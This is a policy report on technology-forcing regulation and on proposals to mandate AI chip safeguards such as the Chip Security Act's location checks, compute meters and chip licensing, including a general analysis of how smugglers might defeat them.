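# Technology-forcing regulation and the case for mandating AI chip safeguards before they are ready

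## What technology-forcing regulation is and why it bears on AI chips

Technology-forcing regulation sets a legal requirement that available technology cannot yet meet, so firms have to develop technology that can. The phrase took hold in American environmental law in the 1970s. The standard example is the Clean Air Act of 1970, which gave carmakers until 1975 to cut two exhaust pollutants by 90 percent and until 1976 to do the same for a third. Regulators later took the same approach to pesticides, leaded gasoline and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some lawmakers and researchers now propose something close to it for AI chips, the specialized processors used to train and run AI systems. They would require chips to carry security or verification features before anyone has proven those features in wide use.

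### Forcing, feasibility and research funding

Much regulation requires only what existing equipment can achieve. Such a rule is a feasibility-bound standard, and its statute often contains words such as "feasible" or "practicable". McGarity (1994), in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, describes the asbestos limit that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, adopted in 1986. The agency chose 0.2 fibers per cubic centimeter of air because that was the lowest level most workplaces could feasibly reach, even though it concluded that workers exposed at that level still faced a significant risk of cancer.

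The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took a bigger risk with mirex, a pesticide that the federal government sprayed over the South to kill fire ants. In the 1970s the agency and the other parties to a legal dispute agreed to phase mirex out over two years, although the EPA was also moving to ban the only registered substitute. Lawyers for the agency and for an environmental group predicted that a market without mirex would produce alternatives, and four companies applied to register substitutes within the two years. McGarity calls this kind of decision a "leap of faith." This one was easier than most because the sole manufacturer had already decided to stop making mirex and other firms stood to earn money by replacing it.

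A government can also fund research without requiring anything. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018), a review of the expert literature, concludes that research funding and regulation work well together. While the law was requiring power plants to cut sulfur emissions, the EPA shared the cost of three pilot plants that tested competing designs of scrubber, the device that removes sulfur from smoke. Scrubbers ended up costing far less than the industry had projected.

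Regulators also choose between a performance standard, which fixes the result and leaves the method to the firm, and a design standard, which prescribes a particular device or method. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, point out that either can force technology, because the law can demand a level of performance that nobody can reach yet or a specific device that experts expect engineers to perfect. The distinction blurs in practice, because a regulator who bases the required performance on a single prototype has more or less chosen the device. Hart finds that performance standards usually lead to more innovation, with exceptions. One exception was US fuel economy standards in the 1990s and 2000s, which were so loose that carmakers used better engines to make cars more powerful and heavier rather than to save fuel.

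### The economic case, and why the threat has to be credible

The case for technology-forcing regulation starts with harm to outsiders. A steel mill that dumps waste in a pond saves money, its customers get cheaper steel, and neither has much reason to pay for a filter. Inventing a filter also costs more than copying one, so each firm would rather wait for a rival to invent it.

Firms also know more than regulators about their own processes and costs, and Hart notes that they gain leverage when a rule looks expensive, so they have reason to understate what they could do. The US government sued the Detroit carmakers in 1969 for colluding to suppress emission controls, and power companies forecast bankruptcies from scrubbers that turned out to be affordable. A regulator who asks only for what the industry calls feasible may get very little, while a forcing rule makes firms bear the cost of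 finding out what they can do.

Because regulators don't know exactly what engineers can achieve, they can also overestimate it. Lee and colleagues warn that this mistake may lead them to force technology that costs too much or never meets the goal. *Technology-forcing through environmental regulation* (Nentjes, de Vries and Wiersma, 2007) models the problem in terms of uncertainty about unexplored technologies, the time firms get to comply, and the highest cost the regulator will accept. A short deadline brings the benefit sooner but leaves less room for error.

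Technology-forcing regulation works only if firms believe the rule will be enforced. A firm facing an expensive rule can invent something, lobby, sue, move production abroad or cheat, and it will invest in invention when the other options look unlikely to work. The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave compared US rules on car exhaust with US rules on car safety from the same period, and attributed the better result on exhaust to credibility. In Lee and colleagues' account of the argument, the EPA depended on Congress for any delay, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own standards and carmakers knew it. Lee and colleagues are not fully persuaded, objecting that the comparison treats the technology as a "black box" and overlooks how hard each device was to build.

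Keeping a way to relax a rule is prudent, but it can make the rule less credible. A waiver, a legal power to suspend or relax a requirement that firms cannot meet or that does harm, protects the public from an impossible rule but also gives firms something to lobby for. When the EPA moved its deadline for cutting lead in gasoline from 1979 to 1982, a small industry of "blenders" grew up to exploit an exemption for small refiners, and these firms did not want leaded gasoline to disappear. McGarity concludes that a government can lengthen a phase-out much more easily than it can shorten one. There may be a middle course. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* models the threat of regulation as a policy in its own right and finds that in some settings a government does best to regulate with some probability rather than with certainty.

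### AI chips and the gap in export controls

In this report, an AI chip is a high-end processor built for AI work in data centers. These chips descend from graphics processors, and the developer of a leading AI system may use 100,000 or more of them at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments take an interest in the hardware. A chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model. Large clusters use enough electricity to be noticeable, and computing power is easy to count. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia dominates design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential equipment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp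 and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023. A rule aimed at them therefore need not affect phones or cars.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and issued a second round of rules a year later, aiming to limit adversaries' use of the chips for military work and surveillance. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a country or user not allowed to have it, typically through a third country. Estimates of its scale vary widely. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) puts it at tens of thousands of chips a year. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which advocates a law against smuggling, gives an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. But Belfield (2025), in *Domestic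 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that most assessments find diversion small. All of these figures deserve caution because smugglers don't report their shipments.

Officials can examine a buyer before a chip ships, but export controls give them no way to verify where the chip goes or who uses it after the sale (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A safeguard built into the chip or its firmware (the low-level software built into it) would travel with the chip. Such safeguards are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, and they report on, verify or limit how the chip is used.

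Location verification is the example closest to becoming law. It means confirming where a chip is by any method, from an inspector's visit to the timing of signals. In the ping-based version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the cryptographically signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. The signed reply is a form of attestation, a statement about a chip's identity or state that others can check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled chips. The July 2025 text posted by the House Rules Committee allows software, firmware, hardware or physical methods, which makes it closer to a performance standard than a design standard.

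The mechanisms differ widely in readiness. Engineers often grade readiness by technology readiness level (TRL), a scale from 1 (a concept) to 9 (proven in operation). Ansari counts levels 7 to 9 as deployable now and levels 2 and 3 as still needing research. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, judges software-based location checks feasible in the near future, at a likely cost of under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Other mechanisms may need years of work. Even a mechanism with a prototype is immature for the purposes of a mandate until someone has shown that it works at the scale and against the opponents the law needs it to handle.

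### The argument for a mandate

Participants in the chip debate seldom use the term "technology-forcing." Several of them make arguments that resemble it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, suggest that export rules and other requirements could "create a demand for the technology." In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the proposal is for regulators to consider a staged compliance delay, because some mechanisms could come quickly and others only after years of research. Laid out in full, the case for requiring an unproven safeguard needs four premises:

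1. The safeguard is needed.
2. The market will not supply it in time.
3. A mandate would bring it about.
4. If the mandate fails, the government can correct the failure at a tolerable cost.

Whether a mandate is needed depends partly on the scale of chip diversion, which is disputed, and partly on how much harm a diverted chip can do. Neither is an engineering question, and a mandate could be technically perfect and still not be worth having.

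There is fair evidence that the market will be slow to develop chip safeguards on its own. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that a chipmaker earns the same on a chip that is later smuggled as on one that isn't. Nvidia also fears that any talk of tracking will make overseas customers trust it less, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But O'Gara and colleagues see commercial uses for the same safeguards, so chipmakers may eventually want some of what a mandate would require. A company could stop customers from using gaming chips in data centers in breach of its terms, and governments that trusted the checks might restrict sales to fewer countries.

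The two camps disagree about whether a mandate would produce a working safeguard. Trade associations have asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. They also want validation at global scale. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, since the associations oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence. It adds that Nvidia has described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop." The Catch-22 reply is a good one on scale, because only wide use can prove that a system copes with wide use. It is weaker on security, because hired attackers can try to break a location check in a laboratory long before a law requires it.

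The sharpest disagreement is over the harm a failed mandate would do. Ansari argues that regulations should not treat mechanisms that still need research as if they already existed, because the result is "unenforceable mandates that erode regulatory credibility," and would fund the research instead. Belfield would leave on-chip features to the third phase of an international agreement, after engineers have had time to develop them. But waiting is also risky, because Ansari warns that governments can impose such features only while a few allied countries make nearly all advanced chips, which may not last. McGarity's rule of thumb is that technology-forcing suits cases where inaction does severe harm and a failed attempt does not. Congress declined to ban the internal combustion engine in the early 1970s because it could not risk having no replacement.

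Chip safeguards could also fail less visibly, through false assurance, which is the harm done when people rely on a safeguard that does not work. If a location check is easy to fool, officials may approve larger shipments because they trust it, and be worse off than with no check at all.

### Emissions do not fight back

The main objection to borrowing from environmental law is that smugglers and foreign states can study a chip for weaknesses and defeat its safeguards, whereas pollution does not adapt to the equipment that controls it. A determined adversary is a person, company or state that gains from defeating a mechanism and will spend money and adapt to do so. O'Gara and colleagues want safeguards to hold against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, who may have physical access to the chip for months. Ansari proposes tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterward that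 someone interfered, and thinks tamper-proof hardware, which would prevent interference altogether, is the wrong goal. Tamper-evident hardware helps only if an inspector later examines the chip.

People have cheated on environmental rules too. Volkswagen built "defeat devices" that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust until the test was over. Drivers in the 1980s damaged the narrow fuel inlets on their cars so that they could pump in cheaper leaded gasoline, which ruined the catalytic converters. Volkswagen and the drivers wanted to save money, and an official with a probe in the exhaust pipe could in principle catch them. A government that wants AI chips for its military has a larger budget and a strong reason to hide that it has defeated the safeguards.

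We can therefore learn something about chips from earlier mandates, but more from some than from others. We can judge how closely each one resembles a mandate for chip safeguards by asking five questions about it.

1. Did a prototype exist? Improving a device that works is a smaller task than inventing one.
2. Could the regulator measure success? Instruments can sample exhaust gas, while a smuggled chip that passes its location check leaves nothing to count.
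3. Did those who had to comply gain from failure? A firm that profits when the deadline slips has little reason to try hard, and its reports of difficulty are worth less.
4. Who would try to defeat the mechanism? It might be nobody, a few thrifty drivers or a foreign intelligence service.
5. What happened when the deadline was missed? Governments have granted waivers, collected penalties, rewritten the rule and sometimes let it lapse.

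## The Chip Security Act and the location of exported chips

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a reliable check on where exported AI chips go, so that officials can detect diversion to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in the House in May 2025. By the summer of 2026, the bill had a longer deadline, a wider choice of methods and several new provisions that would let the government require less.

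### How the text changed

The original bill, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act*, gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. An amendment of August 2025, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), extended the deadline to one year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee kept the one-year deadline in the revised version it passed by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered the bill again as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. That text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), differs from the original in much more than its deadline.

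| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main duty | 180 days | One year, with a report to Congress at 210 days and proposed regulations at 270 |
| What a chip needs | Location verification | A mechanism for checking whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Limit on the duty | Techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment | The same, and only so far as the Secretary's own recommendations go |
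| Accepted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical security | The same, with audits, company attestations and pings as named examples |
| Reports of trouble | License holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden places |
| Later mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
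| Waiver | None | Available on grounds of competitiveness and national security |

The list of methods for Commerce to study also shrank. The 2025 list included verifying what kind of work a chip is doing and altering the function of illegally acquired chips. The June list includes neither, although Commerce could still study any other method it thinks appropriate.

Lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put the bill into the defense package alongside two other measures on China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, Nvidia's advanced data-center line, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its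 own. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval when he signed off on all three measures on December 3, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's account that he had never before signaled support for them.

Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links the new momentum to a national-security scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who resigned in November and returned 11 days later. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a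 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. On December 7, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

Negotiators may have changed individual clauses since June, but the basic choice of methods seems unchanged. Faisal describes the December measure as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring."

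### What the Act would force

The Act's main duty is an unusually strict feasibility-bound standard. The June text limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, not on the date when firms have to comply. Read literally, it would exclude a technique that engineers perfected eight months after enactment, even if the rule took effect four months after that. By contrast, Congress gave carmakers in 1970 about five years to reach a target that nobody could meet when the law passed. The 2025 bill uses the same enactment-date wording, so the main duty was never technology-forcing. The 180-day deadline would have pushed firms to quickly deploy something they could already build.

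Later drafts loosened the duty further. The committee version of March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable." By June, the draft instead required it to "the extent consistent with the recommendations" that the Secretary sends to Congress, which lets the Secretary help decide how much the law requires of the Secretary. The recommendations must be technically feasible and cost-effective, and must protect American leadership in the technology.

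A company could also comply without any new technology. The bill counts periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site as a chip security mechanism. It also counts periodic attestations, in which a company certifies that it can account for all its chips. Attestation is open to firms with headquarters in the United States, their subsidiaries and other organizations that Commerce judges reliable. An American firm that relies on it must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia could probably do that by keeping good records and locking the building. The June text does not require the tags that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for at the December 3 hearing, where she said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged."

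Rehman, who claims no legal experience, points out a weakness in the audit option. The bill calls for "periodic" inspections, and a buyer who knows when the inspector is coming can bring chips back for the day or move incriminating equipment out. Inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The bill leaves the details to the Commerce Department, which could require such inspections in its regulations.

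The Act could still force development through its provisions on later "enhancements". Within two years of enactment, and annually for three years after that, Commerce would have to assess whether better mechanisms should replace or strengthen the first ones. In the two years after finishing an assessment, it could require any mechanisms it found appropriate. The enactment-date limit does not apply to these requirements, so Commerce could set a standard that no chip yet meets and give the industry time to reach it. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until about the end of 2030 to act on the first assessment.

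The word "may" gives a firm only a weak reason to invest in stronger safeguards, because the requirement might never come. Gerard and Lave found the same credibility problem in the car industry. The 2025 bill's "shall" was less firm than it looks, because it applied only to mechanisms the Secretary had already judged appropriate.

The assessments could be useful even if no requirement followed. Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, their effect on performance and any new vulnerabilities they introduce. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating each method at scale, which is the most important number for a security feature because a smuggler will compare it with the profit on a chip.

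The bill also offers chipmakers an incentive. Commerce must report on whether to relax export controls for chips that carry the mechanisms, so a company with a convincing safeguard might be able to sell to more customers. This could be a better reason to innovate than an optional rule in 2030.

Under the June text, nothing in the section "directs" Commerce to require a kill switch (which would shut a chip off remotely), geofencing (which would stop it from working outside a set area), or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. But this wording does not forbid Commerce from requiring them, and the text leaves the department's other export-control powers intact. A future Secretary could argue that the power to require enhancements covers a hardware change, although chipmakers could fairly reply that Congress plainly did not want one.

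To use the waiver, Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that its existing powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips that carry no such safeguards. Showing that the rule was impossible to meet would not be enough. Commerce would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis. But a Secretary who wanted a weak rule would hardly need the waiver, because the main duty already depends on the Secretary's recommendations. A company that breaks the rule faces penalties under existing export-control law, but the June text sets no penalty for Commerce if it misses its deadlines.

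### How a ping shows where a chip is

The only specific technical method in the June text is ping-based location verification using a "trusted landmark server," a computer whose position the verifier knows. The check has four steps.

1. The server picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
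3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Suppose the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. The signal traveled out and back, so it took at most 2 milliseconds each way. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, which puts the chip within about 400 km. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because an attacker could set up a radio link faster than fiber. That raises the limit to about 600 km.

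If the server is in Singapore, a 600 km radius includes Kuala Lumpur but no part of mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 km away at its closest. Even a 12-millisecond reply would rule out the mainland. If the server is in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, the reply would need to come back within about a millisecond to rule it out. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

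Real replies take longer than the ideal because cables don't run straight, routers delay traffic and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore proves that the key is close, though a nearby key can also reply slowly. Slowing the signal down cannot make a distant chip appear to be near Singapore.

Engineers have built prototypes of location verification on the H100, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Blackwell. Voltgrid News's *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell neighboring data centers apart, and it is far coarser than the accuracy US rules require for locating mobile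 phones in emergency calls. Light in fiber travels 20 miles and back in a third of a millisecond, so a verifier would need a landmark server close to the chip to get that precision.

### What the check assumes about the secret key

The check locates the key, and a verifier can treat the key's location as the chip's only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip.

A smuggler could move a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer behind to answer the server. If the key is still inside the chip, the computer has to forward the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the round trip takes at least about 17 milliseconds, and a server with a 4-millisecond limit will reject the reply. If the smuggler has extracted the key, the computer in Singapore can sign the number itself, and the check passes while the chip works in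 China. The number has to be random because a smuggler who could predict it could have the chip sign the answers in advance.

The method's usefulness therefore depends on how hard it is to extract a key. If every chip has its own key and each extraction takes a laboratory weeks, a smuggler with thousands of chips would probably look for an easier route. A software flaw that let anyone read the keys would defeat the whole scheme at once. Voltgrid News reports a warning that an attacker with enough money could fake a permitted location. A foreign intelligence service might well spend more on a key than any smuggler would.

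A correct location also does not show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a Malaysian data center over the internet, and every chip there would pass the check by reporting its true location. The June text directs Commerce to look for mechanisms that detect illegal access as well as illegal diversion, but the main duty it imposes covers only diversion. Congress would deal with remote access mainly through the AI Overwatch Act.

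### When a chip does not answer

Smugglers can disconnect a chip from the internet, which is much easier than extracting its key. The server then receives no response, and it cannot distinguish a smuggled chip from one that is broken, switched off, in a warehouse or behind a strict firewall. Some honest customers also keep sensitive systems offline on purpose.

Silence can still justify an investigation. One chip that stops responding means little, but if a thousand stopped a month after delivery to a new company, it would be worth sending an inspector to count them. The June text allows for this by letting Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, after giving firms reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The 2025 bill made reporting compulsory, but only once there was credible information that something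 had gone wrong, which smugglers would try to prevent anyone from getting.

If Commerce requires owners to explain why a chip has stopped reporting its location, disconnecting the chip becomes risky for whoever bought it. A smuggler would face no such risk if Commerce merely recorded the lost contact. Either way, a chip without a kill switch keeps working in China. The penalty would fall on the buyer or exporter, and penalties have little effect on a shell company that has already closed.

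Commerce could also use the check to measure diversion, which nobody now does well. The June text would allow the department to keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. Officials could then count the chips that are unaccounted for, though the count would wrongly include chips that are merely broken or offline and would miss any chip whose key someone had copied.

### The dispute over feasibility

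The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main trade group for American chipmakers, has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The trade associations asked for the mechanisms to be validated at global scale before legislation, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that this is a Catch-22. Both sides took these positions when there had been little deployment, but there had been more by the end of 2026.

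In November 2026, Newsroom America summarized an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were technically doable. Foster has an interest in the claim because he is a sponsor of the bill, but it is consistent with Nvidia's own description of software-based location verification as feasible to develop.

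Nvidia had also built Fleet Intelligence, software introduced in 2025 that lets data-center operators monitor their Nvidia chips. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the service tracks the health of large groups of chips and checks their integrity, and Nvidia made it generally available at no cost in May 2026. It also lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and those records are used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered an earlier report that cloud companies in the region were joining a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

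On November 30, 2026, Nvidia went further and expanded its export-compliance programs, announcing that it will require Fleet Intelligence at "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* that the software already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Nvidia says its purpose is to "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion," as Martin (2026) quotes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

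This makes it hard to call the software untested, but it is weaker evidence that the method works everywhere. Fleet Intelligence covers about 100,000 chips, as many as one leading AI developer may use by itself. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, no list of covered models and no total to compare with the 100,000. Nvidia also did not explain what will happen to a neocloud that refuses. The software relies on signed reports, which work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin line. The Act would apply to resales inside foreign countries as well as to new exports, so sellers of older chips might have to use audits instead.

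Nearly all the evidence also comes from cooperative customers. An operator who installs free monitoring software has no reason to attack it, so its use on 100,000 such operators' chips shows that the system can handle the traffic, but not how well it would resist someone with a laboratory and a reason to cheat. The two sides of the debate tend to mean different things by "feasible". Advocates are right that Nvidia can build and run a location check, but the industry can still fairly object that nobody has shown how hard the check is to fool.

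The Act limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. Nvidia put Fleet Intelligence into wide use before that day and, perhaps without intending to, made it much harder to argue that software location checks are not feasible.

The threat of the bill probably sped up the requirement Nvidia announced in November, but nobody outside the company can say by how much. Nvidia introduced the software in the same year that Huizenga introduced the bill, but the bill may not have been the reason, because data-center operators want to monitor their chips anyway. The November requirement also had a more immediate cause, since Nvidia announced it the day before Huang was due to face questions in Congress about reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition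 to tighter controls. At the hearing on December 3, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier export bill.

### How much smuggling there is to catch

Huang acknowledged at the same hearing that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. The remaining disagreement is over how many chips are smuggled, with estimates ranging from a small number to 140,000 a year.

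FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites press reports as evidence. The Financial Times reported that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. Reuters reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The press also reported that investigators were looking into how chips made by TSMC ended up inside an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei.

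The Financial Times figure is the most useful for judging scale. The Action Fund's estimate for 2024 implies a price of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion buys 20,000 to 28,000 chips, and a full year at the same pace would be about 80,000 to 110,000. That is below the Action Fund's total but hard to reconcile with the view that diversion is small. The comparison is rough because black-market prices vary and nobody knows whether the pace held for the rest of the year.

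If the DeepSeek report is right, smuggled chips helped to train a leading Chinese model, and even a modest number of diverted chips could cause harm in the hands of a capable developer.

The Huawei case is weaker support for this bill. In that case, chips that TSMC manufactured turned up in a Chinese company's own product. A location check on exported Nvidia chips would not have caught this, and the June text exempts manufacturers that do not also design the chips.

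FDD Action argues more convincingly that the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot keep up with diversion on this scale. Officials who have to visit data centers in person will always see only a few. An automatic check could help them choose which ones to visit, and it would save them time even if a skilled attacker could fool it.

### Cybersecurity, foreign buyers and China

Any system that answers messages from outside gives attackers something to probe. A flaw in the location software could let them into a data center, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would interest spies and thieves. To address the first risk, the June text does not direct any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine the cybersecurity" of a chip, and it requires Commerce to study new vulnerabilities before adding anything. Commerce must also prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity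 when it considers enhancements. The ping is a fairly modest addition, since the chip receives a random number and returns a signature. A remote kill switch would be far more dangerous, because an attacker who took control of it could turn off a customer's computers. The central record is harder to defend, and Commerce would have to protect it as carefully as any other list of sensitive sites.

Foreign buyers may object even if the software is secure, as Nvidia has long feared. A company in Malaysia might reasonably dislike a US government department knowing where its chips are and who uses them. Supporters can answer that trusted checks would let the United States sell more chips to more countries with less paperwork, an aim listed in the 2025 bill. The June text would also let Commerce vary the mechanisms by region and company, and it allows for local laws that protect privacy or require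 data to stay in the country.

Nvidia's November announcement weakens the company's own version of this objection, because it now plans to require location software from many of the foreign customers it was worried about losing. Buyers might still accept a check run by their supplier more readily than one ordered by Washington, but the difference is smaller than it sounds because American government audits already use the supplier's records. How many buyers would leave depends on whether another company can sell them comparable chips, which is presumably why the June text requires Commerce to assess foreign competition every year.

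In July 2026 the Chinese government denounced all three measures in the package as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Much of that complaint applies to the other two bills, which would cut off sales of chips and of the machines that make them. The Chip Security Act would affect China mostly by making it harder to obtain chips that American law already bars it from getting.

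Chinese customers could retaliate by buying fewer of the chips they are still allowed to have. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to Faisal. But Nvidia has stopped selling the more powerful H200 there and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it no longer counts on most of the revenue Beijing could threaten to take away.

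## Chip mechanisms that still need research

A location check shows where a chip is but not what its owner does with it. A government that wanted to limit the largest AI training runs, or confirm that a rival was limiting its own, would need hardware that can report on a chip's work or restrict it. Researchers have proposed counting computation on the chip, making the chip stop unless its owner holds a valid license, and putting it in an enclosure with a separate secure processor that checks whether it follows agreed rules. Parts of each exist, but when Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had publicly tested a complete version against physical attack. A law requiring these mechanisms would therefore be fully technology-forcing, unlike the main duty in the Chip Security Act.

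### Counting computation

The amount of computation used to train an AI model is a rough guide to how capable it will be, and some laws already rely on it. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the calculations that an AI chip performs. Developers report these totals themselves, and Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to check them.

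O'Gara and colleagues describe a design in which a meter records the chip's activity and a protected part of the chip signs the reading with a private key, so that an inspector can confirm which chip it came from. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. But Nvidia built them for debugging, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against anyone who wants to falsify the counts. He would use them for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

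A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which makes it hard to count the run's total operations. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B would report 3,000, the correct figure, but A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its operations twice.

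*Part II*, the technical volume of a three-part study (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), avoids this by having each chip keep a list with a separate figure for every chip that contributed to its data. When new data arrives, the chip merges the sender's list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each contributor. A's list then shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes these chips routinely send each other.

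A developer could also split one large run into several that each stay below the limit, passing the half-trained model from one to the next as if it were ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne would require the developer either to have an auditor vouch for outside data or to wait before using it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a developer would need ten runs and more than two years to reach 10²⁷.

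Even a perfect meter would measure only how much computation a developer uses, not how capable the resulting model is. Developers learn each year to get the same performance from less computation, and adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train it. Ansari also describes a loophole in which a developer trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. A legislature that required meters would have to keep revising the threshold.

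### Licenses that run out

Under a licensing scheme, a chip has an allowance of computation that shrinks as the chip runs. Before the allowance runs out, the owner asks a regulator for a new license. The regulator signs one for that particular chip, and the chip checks the signature and restores the allowance. Researchers call this offline licensing because the owner can deliver the license by any route, including by hand to a data center with no internet connection.

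A chip that needs periodic licenses slows down or stops if a new one doesn't arrive. In a design from the research organization RAND, it falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. This would close the largest gap in location checks, because a smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet and keep using it, but a licensed chip needs new licenses from the regulator. However, a chip with a three-month license could work in the wrong country for up to three months, and shorter licenses would cause more trouble for honest owners.

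The most detailed design, by the researcher James Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some logic the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects each block would need to be larger once engineers added proper defenses. Even blocks five times as large would use 2.5 percent of the transistors, so space on the chip looks like a smaller problem than making thousands of exposed blocks secure.

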